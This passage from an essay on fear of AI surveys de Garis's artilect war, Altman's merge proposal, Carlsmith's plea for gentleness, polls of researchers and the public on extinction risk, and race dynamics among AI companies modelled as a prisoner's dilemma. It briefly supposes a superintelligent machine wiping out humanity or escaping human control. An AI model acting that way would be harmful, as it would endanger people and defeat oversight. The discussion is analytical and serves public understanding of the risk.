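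In Hugo de Garis's forecast, the Terrans realise that they must attack before the artilects are too strong, the Cosmists expect the attack and arm themselves, and billions of people die. Humans go to war with each other before the machines have done anything, out of the same kind of mutual fear that could set humans against machines.

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He reports that the vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, so roughly half the audience voted to build them even after hearing a lecture about human extinction. He gives no counts, however, and people who choose to attend such a talk are an unusual group.

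The *Cyborgs* in de Garis's scheme would avoid the choice by adding artificial parts to their own brains and becoming artilects themselves. Altman made a similar case for merging with machines in his essay "The Merge". AI Impacts dates the essay to 2015, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* and Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* date it to 2017. Altman predicted a conflict between two species and saw merging as a way to avoid it, because everyone would then be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

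Altman did write about the danger in 2015, but in a different essay. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he says that a machine probably wouldn't care about people much either way, and might wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal. This account involves no rivalry over rank, and he wrote it two years before he described the danger as a contest for dominance.

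Sam Altman's two examples of merging with AI were plugging electrodes into our brains and becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that the second isn't a merger, because a friend can still have different aims.

Joining a brain to an artilect with electrodes raises a harder problem, because the brain would do almost none of the processing. De Garis estimated that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second and that a handheld artilect could process 10⁴⁰, so a person's brain would do about one part in 10²⁴ of the total. No such device exists, but even with an implant a thousand times as fast as her brain, her brain would do only about 0.1% of the processing. She could still be in charge if the implant's goals matched hers, but someone would have to make sure that they did, which is the problem that merging was supposed to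 avoid. De Garis's Terrans see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect for much the same reason.

### Carlsmith's wish for gentleness

A person can also take the danger seriously and regret that fear takes up so much of the discussion. Carlsmith describes the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith wishes people could meet a new kind of mind with some of that patience and wonder. He thinks the words "tool" and "competitor" make people think of power and fear, and that "fellow creature" leaves more room for care and curiosity.

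Carlsmith admits that Foster had little to fear, because he was more powerful than the octopus he befriended. Treadwell approached grizzly bears with similar affection, and a bear killed and ate him. Carlsmith argues that makers can be both curious and cautious about a new mind, as a good vet is with a frightened horse. Makers whose first reaction was wonder might even be safer in some ways, because they might study their machines more closely and the machines would have less reason to expect an attack.

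### What people say in surveys

Humans are the only species we can survey about this fear. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 responses. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, adds that across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

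Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and because many people give round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

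The answers also vary with the wording of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across differently worded questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics' concern that the framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The main question also doesn't say how the disaster happens, so a researcher could answer 10% because she expects terrorists to use AI to make a virus, without thinking that any machine would take control.

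Who is asked matters even more. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. They had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most people.

Language models are not primates, but their estimates of AI risk are weak evidence that other intelligent species would share our fear. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers clustered near the researchers' latest median. Kauk says that these are not independent judgments, because the models probably repeat what is in their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

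How worried the public seems about AI depends on the question. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports on a poll that gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction. Only 9% to 16% in each country put robots or AI among the three likeliest, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. The two results are compatible, because someone can think AI is a moderate risk and nuclear war a bigger one.

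Attitudes also differ a lot between countries. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found strong concern about the dangers of AI among 40% of Generation Z, people born roughly between 1997 and 2012, in both the United States and India. The figure was about 13% in China, and Italy was also near the bottom. Yet in a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, which IT-Online summarises, Italy was among the most worried, with about half of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew interviewed adults of all ages and asked a much broader question, so both surveys may be right.

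Opinion can also change quickly. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians think AI's risks to society outweigh its benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. But in many of the countries Ipsos surveyed between 2022 and 2025, a growing share of respondents said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

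Most of these questions are about AI in general, so someone who says she is worried may be thinking of her job rather than of a more intelligent species. The answers still count against the simplest form of the projection objection. Young people in China and the United States have the same primate ancestors, so ancestry can't explain why one group is three times as likely to be worried. News, experience of new technology and trust in government might, though the surveys don't measure how much each contributes. Ancestry may still explain why humans are capable of this fear at all, but a fair test of that would need a species with different ancestors.

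### Seeing the danger and building anyway

In a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as important. Only about 2% of voters expected extinction and ranked AI as important. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

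Some of them may have answered the pollster with little thought. Others may have believed they could do nothing. In the Politico poll, which had a more direct question about a remedy, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue.

Many of the people building AI have thought about it a great deal and are afraid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The same week,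 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Russell told Gardels' magazine that the heads of these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one stopped until someone solved the problem of control, investors would fire him and the others would carry on. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop but will only if everyone else does.

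A simple model shows how careful makers can get into this position. Suppose that ten companies could each build a superintelligence, and that each one that builds has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company values a safe future at 100 and its profit from building at G, and it would lose both in a catastrophe. If nine companies build and the tenth holds back, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 18.3% to 16.6%. The tenth therefore does better to build if

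0.98¹⁰ × (100 + G) > 0.98⁹ × 100,

which is true if G is above about 2. But the companies would all be better off stopping together unless

0.98¹⁰ × (100 + G) > 100,

which requires G to be above about 22. If the profit is between 2 and 22, every company builds, although each would prefer that none did. The table shows how the problem grows with the number of makers.

| Number of makers | Chance of catastrophe if all build | Profits at which each builds although all would rather stop |
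|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | None |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.0 to 4.1 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0 to 22.4 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 2.0 to 174.6 |

In reality, each company would probably earn less if there were fifty of them, which would narrow the range. Their risks might not be independent either. If they all used the same flawed method, one company holding back would make even less difference, and it would have even less reason to do so.

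None of these companies is aggressive, and all of them know the risk. Peaceful elephants in ten competing herds could make the same mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a 2025 study that asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds. It lists competitive dynamics among the five most likely sources of severe harm. De Garis predicted in 2008 that a huge industry and the military rivalry between China and the United States would make artilects very hard to stop.

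Values can also keep a species that shares the fear from acting on it. When the Māori invaded the Chatham Islands, the Moriori could see that they were in danger and held a council to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders held that their law against killing applied even when their own lives were at stake, and the elders' view prevailed.

Makers who could agree to stop would escape the race. When a honeybee swarm needs a new nest, its scouts compare sites until they agree on one, and the whole swarm moves there. A species that made all its decisions this way would be in the first row of the table, where no maker has to worry about what a rival will do.

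Even that species might build the machine because it was so useful. Russell mentions a kind of sloth that seems to have become addicted to a Valium-like substance in its food and no longer bothers to breed, even though no rivals are pushing it to eat that food.
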